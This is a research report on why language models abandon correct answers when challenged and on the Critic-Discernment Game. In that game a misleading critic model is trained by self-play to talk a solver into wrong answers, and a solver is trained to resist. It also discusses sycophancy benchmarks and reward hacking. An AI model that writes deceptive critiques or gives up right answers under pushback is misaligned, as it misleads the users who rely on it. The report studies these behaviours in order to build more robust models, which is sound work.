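# Training a model to tell helpful critiques from misleading ones

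## Why a model must be able both to accept and to reject criticism

A large language model can change its answer in response to an objection, whether from a user, another model, or a stock line such as "Are you sure?". Sometimes the objection leads to a better answer, but sometimes the model gives up an answer that was right. Researchers have measured both outcomes since at least 2023, and several groups have since tried to train models to tell sound objections from false ones, sometimes by setting them against critics rewarded for misleading them. In this report, the *solver* is the model that answers, and the *critic* is whatever comments on its answer, whether a model or a fixed text.

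Suppose a solver correctly answers 408 for 17 × 24, but answers 394 for 18 × 23 because it forgot to carry the 2 when multiplying 18 by 3. The correct product is 414. After each answer, the critic writes, "You forgot to carry." A solver that always revises when criticised may fix the second answer but will abandon the correct first one, while a solver that never revises will leave the second wrong. Either way, it gets at most one of the two problems right, which is no better than before the criticism. To get both right, it must check the carrying in each problem before deciding whether to revise.

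### What criticism does to accuracy

Two rates describe how a solver responds. The *repair rate*, r, is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after the critique. The *flip rate*, f, is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after it. Write a for the solver's accuracy before any criticism. Its right answers afterwards consist of the ones it had and kept, a(1 − f), plus the ones it gained, (1 − a)r:

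final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting a leaves the change, (1 − a)r − af. Criticism helps on balance only if that is positive, which for any flip rate above zero means

r/f > a/(1 − a)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the accuracy formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, where they call 1 − f the "confidence level" and r the "critique score". Reitich (2026) set out the break-even condition in *Correction and Corruption*. A solver that never revises has r = f = 0, so its accuracy stays at a. A solver that abandons every right answer has f = 1, so its final accuracy cannot exceed 1 − a, even if it repairs every mistake.

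The right-hand side of the condition is the odds that the first answer was right, and it climbs steeply. Take a solver that repairs 40% of its wrong answers and flips 10% of its right ones, so that r/f is 4:

| Initial accuracy | r/f needed to break even | Right answers lost per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers repaired per 1,000 questions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 50 | 200 | 0.650 |
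| 0.85 | about 5.7 | 85 | 60 | 0.825 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 95 | 20 | 0.875 |

The solver reacts to criticism the same way in every row. Only the number of answers it initially gets right changes. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it most affects reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. Reitich points out that at 95% accuracy, no repair rate can make up for a flip rate above 1/19, or about 5%.

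The table assumes that the critic objects to every answer. If it objects to only some, a should be the solver's accuracy on those answers. For example, a critic that objects to every wrong answer of a 95%-accurate solver, but to only one in ten of its right ones, produces 95 false alarms for every 50 valid criticisms, and the threshold falls from 19 to 1.9. Whether a solver gains or loses from criticism can therefore depend on how often the critic objects to right answers.

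A model that is usually right can lose accuracy by revising its answers, even if it corrects a much larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. Yang and colleagues put each question to eleven models a second time, with no critique, and compared the two answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 23.9% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 7.5. But it started with 14.6 right answers for every wrong one, so it needed a ratio of 14.6 to break even, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Meta's much smaller Llama3-8B had a lower ratio, about 5.4, but it needed only 2.4 because more of its first answers were wrong, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%.

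The researchers also could not improve both rates at once by changing the prompt. Averaged over three benchmarks, a prompt that encouraged Llama3-8B to be confident cut its flip rate from 9.1% to 3.8%, but also halved its repair rate, from 29.3% to 14.6%. A prompt to look for errors raised the repair rate to 48.7%, but also raised the flip rate to 32.2%. This trade-off is much of the reason for training the model instead.

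A model's r and f are not fixed. Reitich gave one model's worked solutions to another as it re-solved the same 500 arithmetic problems. With solutions from Mistral, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of 81 wrong answers but lost 114 of 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of 327 wrong answers and lost 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Before-and-after accuracy alone does not show how many answers were repaired and how many were lost. In one published test, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. Reitich shows that this fits anything from eight losses and no repairs to seventeen losses and nine repairs.

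### Right answers abandoned under challenge

The FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) is the early reference point for flips, in which a model changes its answer when challenged. A model answers a classification question. A simulated user then challenges the answer with one of five lines that express doubt or claim authority but give no argument, and the model confirms or changes its choice. Over 67,640 such conversations, with ten models and seven tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers on average and their accuracy fell by 17%. The drop depended very much on the wording of the challenge. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

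Every model in the experiment changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for instance, moved away from 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, and still lost 6.4 points. There is some sensitivity to error here, then, but too little to overcome the base rate. (A model that leaves a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question may also land on another wrong one, so 30.3% overstates GPT-4's repair rate.)

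Laban and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning (further training) the small open model Mistral-7B on example conversations. In half of them the model should change its answer, and in the other half it should keep it. Training on examples from a single task made the problem worse. The best mixture, which combined three tasks and forty challenge lines with ordinary instruction data, cut the average loss from 9.5 points to 3.8. On the hardest tasks and challenges, which they had kept out of training, the loss was still 12.9 points, compared with 26.5 for the original model.

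Models released since 2023 still abandon correct answers when challenged. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), the "I don't think so" challenge lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on trivia questions from 73.1% to 40.1%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports both rates for a small Qwen and a small Llama model under several styles of pushback. The models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers (f), respectively, and corrected 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones (r). Rearranging the break-even condition gives a = r/(r + f), where a is the initial accuracy, so this kind of pushback would help these models only on questions they initially get right less than about a quarter of the time.

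Larger models seem to handle pushback better. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) predicted that, at every scale, pushback would turn right answers wrong (the flip rate) more often than it turned wrong answers right (the repair rate). This did not hold for the larger models. The flip rate was 3.9 times the repair rate in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, about equal to it at 7 to 8 billion, and 0.7 times as large at 14 billion. The repair rates rest on only 120 to 224 episodes per model, though the ratio falls with size in both model families. But when the two rates are equal, pushback leaves accuracy unchanged only if the model starts with half its answers right. Even at the 14-billion-parameter ratio, pushback raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 59%, and a larger model usually starts well above that on easy material.

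*Sycophancy* usually means a model's tendency to side with the user against its own better answer, but some measurements of it also count warranted corrections. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro on mathematics and medical questions, with rebuttals that ranged from plain contradiction to a fabricated citation. It counted sycophancy in 58.19% of cases, but most of these were improvements, with 43.52% of all scored replies going from wrong to right and 14.66% from right to wrong. These are shares of all replies, so they are not r and f. When a model had been wrong, the rebuttal argued for the correct answer, so a model that always gave in would have corrected every wrong answer. *FIGS* (2026), a rival benchmark, rightly criticizes SycEval for putting warranted corrections and unwarranted surrenders under one label.

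*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-max on TRQA, a biology benchmark, fell from 51.16% to 48.84% after critic feedback. The model corrected wrong answers on 4.65% of all questions and gave up right answers on 6.98%. Dividing the first figure by the share of answers that were initially wrong gives r, about 9.5%, and dividing the second by the share that were initially right gives f, about 13.6%. The percentages fit a test of 172 questions, however, so the net decline is four answers.

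*Who Flips?* (2026) gave counterarguments to seven frontier models and found that models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how often they dropped right answers. Which model received the argument mattered more than which model had written it. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models, comparing each replay with a control that left out the challenge. The models' ranking when challenges asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to their ranking when challenges only expressed doubt. On questions with a true answer, one model worked the answer out again and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without showing any work. A single score for "resistance to pushback" is therefore not very informative.

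### Valid feedback that does not get through

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models can be too resistant to criticism as well as too pliable, even under conditions that should have made mistakes easy to fix. When a solver model got a problem wrong, a second model, which could see the correct answer and often the full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with access to all its previous attempts and the feedback on them. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and the nine tasks ranged from trivia to competition mathematics.

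All the solvers improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, even the best remained 15 to 25% short. The researchers had a model classify the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds, and checked a sample of its labels by hand. Depending on the dataset and the version of Claude, between 62.8% and 100% of these errors occurred because the solver failed to use clear and accurate feedback. Poor feedback explained most of the rest. The researchers found no cause for the failures in the solver's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the length of its reasoning. Forcing the solver to avoid its earlier wrong answers helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

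Jiang and colleagues tested only repair. They criticised only wrong answers, so f does not enter into their results, and a solver that changed its mind at every objection would not have been penalised. Feedback can still help. Llama-4-Maverick scored 26.7 points higher on AIME with detailed feedback than when told only that its answer was wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports even more encouraging results. A large model resolved 95.6% of the issues artificially planted in flawed responses with outside feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model resolved 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

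Some repairs owe little to the content of a critique. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models received no feedback except whether their answer to a four-choice question was right or wrong. Their accuracy was still higher than with unaided self-reflection, by margins from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. A model that knows its first choice is wrong can guess among the other three and correct a third of its errors on average. A high repair rate can therefore come from elimination or a fresh attempt at the problem, as well as from understanding the critique.

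Training a model only to reject criticism, or only to accept it, is a poor solution. Laban and colleagues observed that a model trained never to change its answer would show no FlipFlop loss but would be useless to anyone with a valid correction. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues later trained models only to resist persuasion, or only to accept it, and found that each kind of training damaged the other ability.

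### How the training works

Attempts to teach both abilities together use a few standard techniques. One is *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's own attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more probable. With a *verifiable reward*, the score comes from checking the final answer against a known correct one, for instance 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This check is easy to run and its result is hard to dispute, but it limits training to questions with checkable answers. It also does not cover the reasoning, so a solver that ignores the critique and happens to recompute the right answer still gets the full score.

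*Fine-tuning on selected successes* is simpler. The developer samples many responses, keeps those that meet some test, such as ending in the right answer, and trains the model to imitate them. The model learns nothing from the discarded failures, and what it does learn depends on which responses are kept. If most of them show a wrong answer being corrected after criticism, the model may learn to change its answer whenever it is criticized.

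*Preference training* uses the failures too, by pairing a better and a worse response to the same conversation. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, and needs no separate model to assign scores. The better response might keep a right answer after a false critique where the worse one drops it, or accept a valid correction where the worse one refuses it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues first fine-tuned on the better responses alone, then trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pair.

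*Group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's attempts at the same question. The model answers each question several times (four in Xu and colleagues' experiments), and the algorithm scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the group provides no training signal, so it matters what the reward distinguishes.

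In *self-play*, copies of one model, or one model in several roles, play a game in which each role's moves create the situations the others train on. In the Critic-Discernment Game, for example, a helpful critic is rewarded when its critique leads the solver to correct a wrong answer, and a misleading critic is rewarded when its critique leads the solver to change a right answer to a wrong one. As the misleading critic improves, the solver trains against harder false critiques than a fixed list of challenges could provide. However, the players may adapt to each other's habits, so a solver that has learned to reject misleading critiques from its own copy may still be misled by unfamiliar critics.

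## The Critic-Discernment Game: roles, rewards and training

In the Critic-Discernment Game, a solver does not know whether its critic is trying to help it. Wang, Li and colleagues at Soochow University in China built the game and presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*. They wanted a model to get better at checking its own reasoning without people or stronger models marking each step. The only outside information the game needs is a set of problems with their correct answers.

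### How an episode runs

The solver first works through a mathematics problem and gives an answer. A program checks this against the known answer using SymPy, a symbolic algebra library that can recognise when two differently written expressions are equal. The helpful critic writes a critique if the answer is wrong, and the misleading critic writes one if it is right. The solver then receives the problem, its own solution and the critique, and either rejects the critique or revises its answer.

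Both critics see the problem and the solver's solution, but not the correct answer. The helpful critic therefore has to find the mistake itself, unlike the feedback model in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which had access to the answer. The helpful critic is supposed to point out the mistake and leave the correction to the solver, while the misleading critic is supposed to invent a mistake. Because the program checks only the final answer, a solution marked right may still contain a real mistake in its working, and a critic that points it out still counts as misleading.

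Either critic can object to a single sum or to the whole approach. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods that reward individual reasoning steps, because those methods need someone to decide where each step begins and ends and then label it.

In the main experiment, all three roles start as copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a version of the Llama model that had not been trained to follow instructions. They first had to train that version to play the game, using 30,000 examples written by the instruction-trained one.

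The critic's role depends only on whether the solver's first answer was right, so the solver should revise exactly when that answer was wrong. It is therefore unclear whether the solver needs to read the critique.

### What each role earns

Write C₁ = 1 if the first answer is right and C₁ = 0 if it is wrong, and define C₂ in the same way for the answer after the critique. The rewards for one episode are then:

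solver: C₁(C₂ + η) + (1 − C₁)C₂

helpful critic: (1 − C₁)C₂

misleading critic: C₁(1 − C₂)

Here η (eta) is a bonus for getting the problem right at the first attempt. Wang and colleagues define each role's overall reward as the average of these quantities over many answers, critiques and replies. There are only four ways an episode can go:

| First answer | Critic | Final answer | Solver earns | Helpful critic earns | Misleading critic earns |
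|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Misleading | Right | 1 + η | – | 0 |
| Right | Misleading | Wrong | η | – | 1 |
| Wrong | Helpful | Right | 1 | 1 | – |
| Wrong | Helpful | Wrong | 0 | 0 | – |

When the first answer is wrong, the solver and the helpful critic earn the same amount, so their interests coincide. When the first answer is right, the solver and the misleading critic compete for a single point, and the solver gets η regardless of who wins the point.

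In the formula, the bonus depends only on the first answer, although Wang and colleagues describe the larger reward as a prize for answering correctly and then resisting the misleading critic. A solver that answers correctly and then gives in to the critic still earns η. Whether the first answer was right or wrong, finishing with a right answer earns exactly one point more than finishing with a wrong one, so the bonus does not favour either keeping the first answer or changing it.

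The bonus does affect the first answer. With a, r and f as before (initial accuracy, repair rate and flip rate), the solver's average reward is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r + ηa

The first two terms are the final accuracy after criticism, and the third is a bonus for initial accuracy. Suppose the helpful critic gets 60% of wrong answers repaired (r = 0.6), while the misleading critic gets 50% of right answers abandoned (f = 0.5). Without a bonus, a right first answer would earn the solver 0.5 points on average and a wrong one 0.6, so the solver would do better by making a mistake on purpose and letting the helpful critic fix it. Any bonus above 0.1 removes that incentive here, and in general η has to be larger than r + f − 1. Wang and colleagues justify the bonus more simply, on the grounds that solving a problem unaided takes more ability. They do not report the value they used, but their training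 method makes the exact size less important than one would expect from the formula.

### One prompt for both critics

The helpful and misleading critics receive the same prompt, which contains no instruction to deceive the solver. The solver's solution appears in it under the heading "Wrong Answer". The critic must review the solution by quoting and analysing each sentence, then finish by quoting the sentence that contains the first mistake and explaining what is wrong there. In the episodes that Wang and colleagues published, the solver sees only this closing statement.

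The heading is true for the helpful critic but false for the misleading one, and the required format leaves no natural place to say that the solution is correct. At the start of training, then, the misleading critic acts like a misinformed reviewer, looking for a mistake because the prompt says there is one. It becomes deceptive because the researchers keep the critiques that led the solver to abandon right answers and train the critic to write more like them.

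*SPC*, another self-play method, creates its deceiver more directly. Its "sneaky generator" deliberately writes faulty reasoning steps that are meant to be hard to detect, and a critic learns to find them. The deceiver's target is therefore the critic, whereas in the Critic-Discernment Game the deceiver is a critic and its target is the solver.

Wang and colleagues gave both critics the same prompt to keep their styles alike and prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. If one critic were told to help and the other to deceive, their critiques might differ in tone, length or layout. The solver could then learn to accept one style and reject the other without examining any mathematics. A shared prompt removes the most obvious of these clues but cannot rule out others, because the two critics train on different examples after the first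 round and may pick up different habits.

The solver's prompt includes an instruction to evaluate whether the critique is valid and a warning that it might be misleading or irrelevant. If the solver finds the critique valid, it should revise from the faulty step onwards and put its new answer in a box, the usual LaTeX notation for a final answer. If it finds the critique incorrect, it should put the sentence "This critic is not critical." in the box instead. Users who dispute an answer do not usually add that they might be wrong, so the solver gets a more explicit warning in training than it would in most conversations.

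Wang and colleagues also use the fixed sentence to score resistance. The reward formula refers to the correctness of the final answer, but a solver that rejects a critique does not have to restate its answer, so they check whether its reply contains the sentence. If the solver labels a false critique valid, reworks the problem and arrives at the same right answer, it receives full reward under the formula, but its reply does not count as an example of resistance. The misleading critic gets no credit in this case, because its critique succeeds only if the solver omits the sentence and also ends with a wrong answer.

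### From episodes to training examples

To maximise these rewards, Wang and colleagues chose Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), a form of reinforcement learning that fine-tunes the model on selected successes. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes how ReST separates generating examples from training on them, while other methods interleave the two. Wang and colleagues preferred to separate these steps because generating whole conversations while the model is being updated is slow, and because ReST proved more stable in their game than the two alternatives they tried, direct preference optimisation and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

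The reward threshold for keeping an example was 0.5 for the solver and the helpful critic, and 0.75 for the misleading critic. The solver's exact threshold hardly matters because, as *Beyond Human Data* (2023) points out, any threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same examples if every reward is either 0 or 1. The solver's threshold simply filters for success.

The size of η matters little because every example that passes the filter has the same weight in training, whether it earned 1 or 1 + η. A correct first answer enters the solver's training set as a separate example, even if the solver later abandoned it. The reply that abandoned it does not pass the filter, so the bonus does not train the solver to give up correct answers.

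The critics' thresholds have more effect, because each critique has a success rate. Wang and colleagues had the solver answer each problem four times. The helpful critic then wrote eight critiques of every wrong answer, and the misleading critic wrote four of every right one. The solver replied to each critique four times, with some randomness in its word choice so that the replies differed. A problem the solver got right all four times produced 64 replies, and one it got wrong all four times produced 128.

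A misleading critique had to succeed in at least three of its four replies to enter the misleading critic's training set, while a helpful critique needed at least two successes. These counts come from the paper's appendix. In the main text, Wang and colleagues say that the success rate must exceed the threshold, which would strictly require four and three. Under the appendix's counts, a critique that changes the solver's answer in the intended direction half the time has a 31% chance of passing the test for misleading critiques and a 69% chance of passing the test for helpful ones, so the misleading critic learns from a more select group of its own critiques. Four replies are a small sample, so even a helpful critique that works only one time in four would pass about 26% of the time.

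Neither test examines what the critique says. A helpful critique with a muddled diagnosis passes if the solver recovers anyway.

For the solver, Wang and colleagues assembled 10,000 examples of each of three kinds:

- right first answers
- replies that rejected a misleading critique
- replies that corrected a wrong answer after a helpful critique

On problems that a solver gets right 85% of the time, about three-quarters of the critiques in the game would be misleading, even with twice as many critiques for each wrong answer. A solver trained on that unfiltered mixture could do well by rejecting nearly every critique. Using equal numbers of helpful and misleading critiques removes that shortcut, at least within the training set. The 10,000 right first answers contain no critiques and train the solver only to solve problems.

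The problems came from the training sets of GSM8K, with 7,473 problems, and MATH, with 12,000 harder ones. Training ran for two rounds:

1. The three original models play, and the researchers select the successful examples for each role.
2. They fine-tune each model on its own examples.
3. The three trained models play again. The solver now faces a misleading critic that has learned from its earlier successes, and the misleading critic faces a solver that has practised resisting.
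4. The researchers add the new examples to the old ones and fine-tune again, starting once more from the original models.

The final solver is therefore the original model trained on the examples from both rounds, not a further-trained version of the first-round solver. *Beyond Human Data* also restarts from the base model at every round, to limit over-fitting and keep the model from drifting too far from the base model. But it trains on a fresh set of examples each time, whereas Wang and colleagues keep the old ones, so their final solver also learns from examples involving the weaker first-round critic.

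A drawback of ReST is that the solver learns to reproduce the stored replies in full, including any bad reasoning that happened to lead to a good result. *ReST-RL* (2025) instead takes only the opening of an accepted solution, has the model write new endings from that point, and scores those with GRPO, so the stored ending doesn't directly influence what the model learns to write.

### What the episodes look like

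The appendix to the paper by Wang and colleagues contains complete episodes from both rounds. In one first-round episode, the solver must count the ways to arrange the letters of the word THAT. It claims that the word has no repeated letters and calculates 4! = 24. The helpful critic quotes this claim, but its explanation is confused. It first says that repetition is the wrong thing to check and that the letters should be "distinct", which is the same condition. But it also mentions the repeated T, which is enough for the solver to correct its mistake. The solver divides by 2!, the number of ways to order the two Ts, and gets the correct answer, 12. The solver and the helpful critic each earn one point. As the rules intend, the critique pointed to the mistake without giving the new formula or answer.

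In another first-round problem, the solver must find the mean of the reciprocals of the first three prime numbers. It correctly adds 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5 to get 31/30, then divides by 3 to get 31/90. The misleading critic quotes the final line and objects that 31/90 is the reciprocal of the sum of the fractions, not the mean of the first three primes. The first claim is false, because the reciprocal of that sum is 30/31. The second is true but irrelevant, because the problem is to find the mean of the reciprocals.

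The solver nevertheless replies that the critique is valid. It then reworks the problem and reaches 31/90 again, more than once, which is evidence against the critique. Having accepted that there was a mistake, it continues past this result and writes a long chain of supposedly equal fractions in the box for its final answer. Partway along, it tries to simplify 31/90 by dividing the top and bottom by 3, but writes 30 instead of 90 on the bottom. The chain then continues to 31/30. The program marks this as wrong, so the misleading critic earns one point and the solver earns only its bonus.

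Some of the first-round misleading critiques are very weak. One problem gives a distance of 8,205 kilometres and asks how much remains after a driver has covered 907 kilometres on Monday and 582 on Tuesday. The solver correctly answers 6,716. The critic begins in the required format, by quoting a sentence that supposedly contains the first mistake, but then writes, "There is actually no mistake in the given wrong answer." It then suggests that the driver might have covered the two distances in the opposite order, which would not change the total. The solver rejects the critique. Weak critiques like this would be expected when the prompt requires the critic to point out a mistake and it cannot find one, and they would be unlikely to mislead the solver in three replies out of four.

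The solver can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In a second-round problem, Legacy has five bars of gold and her friend Aleena has "2 bars fewer than she has". The solver correctly takes "she" to mean Legacy and values the eight bars at $17,600. The critic objects that the sentence should have named Legacy. The solver is right to reject this objection, which doesn't affect the calculation, but it argues that "she" refers to Aleena, which would give Aleena two bars fewer than herself. The reply still counts as successful resistance because it contains the fixed sentence.

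A harder second-round problem shows that a "correction" can be wrong in almost every line. A polynomial P of degree 2011 takes the values 0, 1, 2, …, 2011 at the points 1, 2, 4, …, 2²⁰¹¹. Its coefficient of x has the form A − 1/Bᴷ, with B prime, and the problem asks for A + B + K. After a vague but broadly fair critique of its first attempt, the solver writes a new derivation that ends in an expression that simplifies to 3. The solver instead states that the expression equals 1 − 1/2²⁰¹¹ and answers 1 + 2 + 2011 = 2014.

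The coefficient is actually 2 − 1/2²⁰¹⁰. The polynomial P(2x) − P(x) − 1 is zero at the 2,011 points 1, 2, 4, …, 2²⁰¹⁰. Comparing its constant term with its x term gives the coefficient as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2²⁰¹⁰, which adds up to that value. The requested sum is therefore 2 + 2 + 2010, which is also 2014. Wang and colleagues present the episode as a successful correction. It is one under the rules of the game, and it would qualify as an example for the solver to imitate.

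The misleading critic also becomes more specific in the second round. In one problem, a company raises $2,500 for charity and gives 80% of it to a foundation with eight organisations. The solver correctly divides $2,000 by eight to get $250 each. The misleading critique says to multiply this by 100/80, giving $312.50. The number looks reasonable because each organisation would receive that amount if the company had given away all the money, and the arithmetic is correct. The solver verifies the multiplication but not the reason for it, and changes its answer to $312.50. Wang and colleagues credit stronger attacks like this for most of the solver's improvement in the second round.

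## What the Critic-Discernment Game improved, and what it did not test

Wang and colleagues mostly tested the trained solver without a critic. In these tests, it solved mathematics problems, judged individual steps of written solutions, rechecked its own answers and reasoned at length about hard problems. They reasoned that a solver that can tell real mistakes from invented ones should understand its own reasoning better, and so do better alone. Critics appear in only one test, a set of matches between solvers and critics from different rounds of training.

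### Solving problems alone

The problems came from the test sets of GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems), and the solver had not trained on them. The table shows the percentage each model got right with a single answer per problem.

| Model | Test | Before the game | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 51.7 |
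| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | 75.1 | 75.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH500 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training | GSM8K | 78.9 | 78.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training | MATH500 | 29.4 | 29.8 | 33.8 |

(For the last model, "before" means after it had learned the format of the game from examples.)

The main Llama model gained almost nothing from the first round. After the second, it had improved on its starting score by 1.5 points on GSM8K (about 20 more problems solved) and 2.3 points on MATH500 (about 12 more). The small Qwen model scored highest on MATH500 after the first round, then lost most of that gain. On GSM8K, it finished with one or two more problems solved than at the start.

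The researchers also had each model answer every problem 8 or 32 times and took the most common answer. This is useful because training a model on its own right answers can make it more consistent without helping it solve anything new, and voting already removes much of the inconsistency. With 32 votes on MATH500, the main Llama model still improved from 63.4% to 66.0%, and Qwen from 62.9% to 65.6%. Across single answers, 8-vote and 32-vote results, only seven of the eighteen scores were higher after one round than before the game. After two rounds, all eighteen were higher than before the game, though some by only a tenth of a point.

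The paper reports a p-value below 0.05 for the improvement in mathematics but does not name the statistical test. A standard paired test counts only the problems that one version of the model gets right and the other gets wrong. The gain of about 12 problems on MATH500 would pass such a test by itself only if fewer than about 35 of the 500 problems were of this kind. Outsiders can count them because a Stanford database entry, AIMS's *Critic-Discernment Game*, has answer-by-answer results for the original Llama and a game-trained version on all 1,819 problems. The entry republishes results and is not an independent repeat of the training.

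The gain also depends on the training algorithm. When Wang and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation to the same game episodes, the main Llama model's score on MATH500 fell to 46.0% with one answer and 54.8% with 32 votes. Training also often led to repetitive text. Proximal policy optimisation reached 51.6% with one answer, about the same as the method they chose, but 62.6% with voting, slightly below the untrained model.

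### Judging a single step

To test whether the solver could recognise mistakes, the researchers showed it a problem, a solution and one marked step, and asked whether the step was correct. They kept only problems that the original Llama got right in most of eight attempts, so that a failure would reflect poor checking and not ignorance of the mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o then located the first mistake in each wrong solution. The finished set had 200 items with faulty steps and 200 with steps from correct solutions.

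Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.3% on GSM8K and from 55.4% to 67.5% on MATH500. This is the largest improvement in the paper. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the untrained model was only slightly better than chance on MATH500, the harder benchmark.

Wang and colleagues also report F1, a score that combines how many of the positive items a model finds with how many of its positive verdicts are right. Together, the two scores show where the improvement occurred. Let T be the share of all items that the model correctly labels positive, and E its error rate, which is 1 minus its accuracy. Then

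F1 = 2T / (2T + E), so T = F1 × E / (2(1 − F1))

On MATH500, F1 rose from 64.4 to 71.4, which puts correct positive verdicts at about 40% of all items both before and after training. Correct negative verdicts rose from about 15% of items to 27%. On GSM8K, the same calculation puts correct positive verdicts at about 51% both times, while correct negative verdicts rose from 14% to 18%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from negative items, which the untrained model too often called positive.

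The paper does not specify whether "positive" refers to faulty steps or sound ones, and the published scores are consistent with either. The appendix does not settle the question, because it reprints the problem-solving prompt where the prompt for this test should be. If "positive" means faulty, the solver learned to stop seeing mistakes in sound steps, as one would hope after practice against misleading critics. If it means sound, the solver learned to catch more real mistakes.

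The test also resembles the solver's training, in which each critique quoted a sentence and called it the first mistake. The solver's own starting model wrote the test solutions, and GPT-4o labeled them. *SPC*, which trains a critic against a generator of faulty steps, tested its critic on outside benchmarks instead. The critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a public collection of solutions for testing whether models can find errors.

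### Rechecking answers and reasoning at length

In the self-correction test, the model answers a problem and is then asked to check its answer step by step again, with no suggestion that anything is wrong. Before testing, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 10,000 examples of such exchanges. In half, the original Llama had kept a right answer, and in the other half it had corrected a wrong one. Fine-tuning first on the game and then on these examples risked making the model forget the game, so they trained the original Llama on a mixture of the two. They trained the comparison model on the self-correction examples alone.

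On GSM8K, rechecking lowered the comparison model's accuracy by 1.5 points, or about 20 problems, and raised the game-trained model's by 0.7 points, or about nine problems. The repair rate hardly changed, but the flip rate fell by more than half. Given these figures and a starting accuracy of about 85%, the comparison model's flip rate must have been no more than about 5%. On MATH500, the net gain rose only from 1.0 to 1.4 points, a difference of two problems.

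The game made the model abandon right answers less often, even when nobody claimed to have found a mistake. But both models had also been trained on this same exchange, so the result does not show how a model trained only on the game would behave.

The test of long reasoning needed even more preparation. Some models solve hard problems by writing thousands of words, trying approaches, questioning them and starting again. An 8-billion-parameter Llama does not do this by itself, so the researchers took solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger open model that does. They first fine-tuned a Llama on QwQ's correct solutions, then had that Llama write its own solutions and kept the correct ones. They then trained the original Llama on this second collection, once with the game examples and once without.

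On the hardest level of MATH500, the model scored 25.3% when trained without the game and 29.7% when trained with it. That difference is fewer than 22 problems, because the hardest level is only part of the 500-problem test. The advantage stayed between three and five points when the models voted over several answers. Copying a larger model's long style of reasoning had already added nearly ten points, more than the game did.

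### How much the critics add

A solver could improve in all these ways without learning anything from critics, since it trains on its own successful replies and a third of them contain no critique. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the game with *Expert Iteration*, which also trains a model on its own successful answers but involves no critics. They ran Expert Iteration for two rounds with the same training budget as the game. They also tried *Step-DPO*, which trains on pairs of better and worse reasoning steps from a dataset made with GPT-4o, and two versions of the game, each with one critic removed.

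| Measure | Original Llama | Expert Iteration | Step-DPO | Full game | Misleading critic only | Helpful critic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 87.2 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| MATH500 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 51.1 |
| Step judging, GSM8K (F1) | 74.0 | 75.4 | 69.8 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
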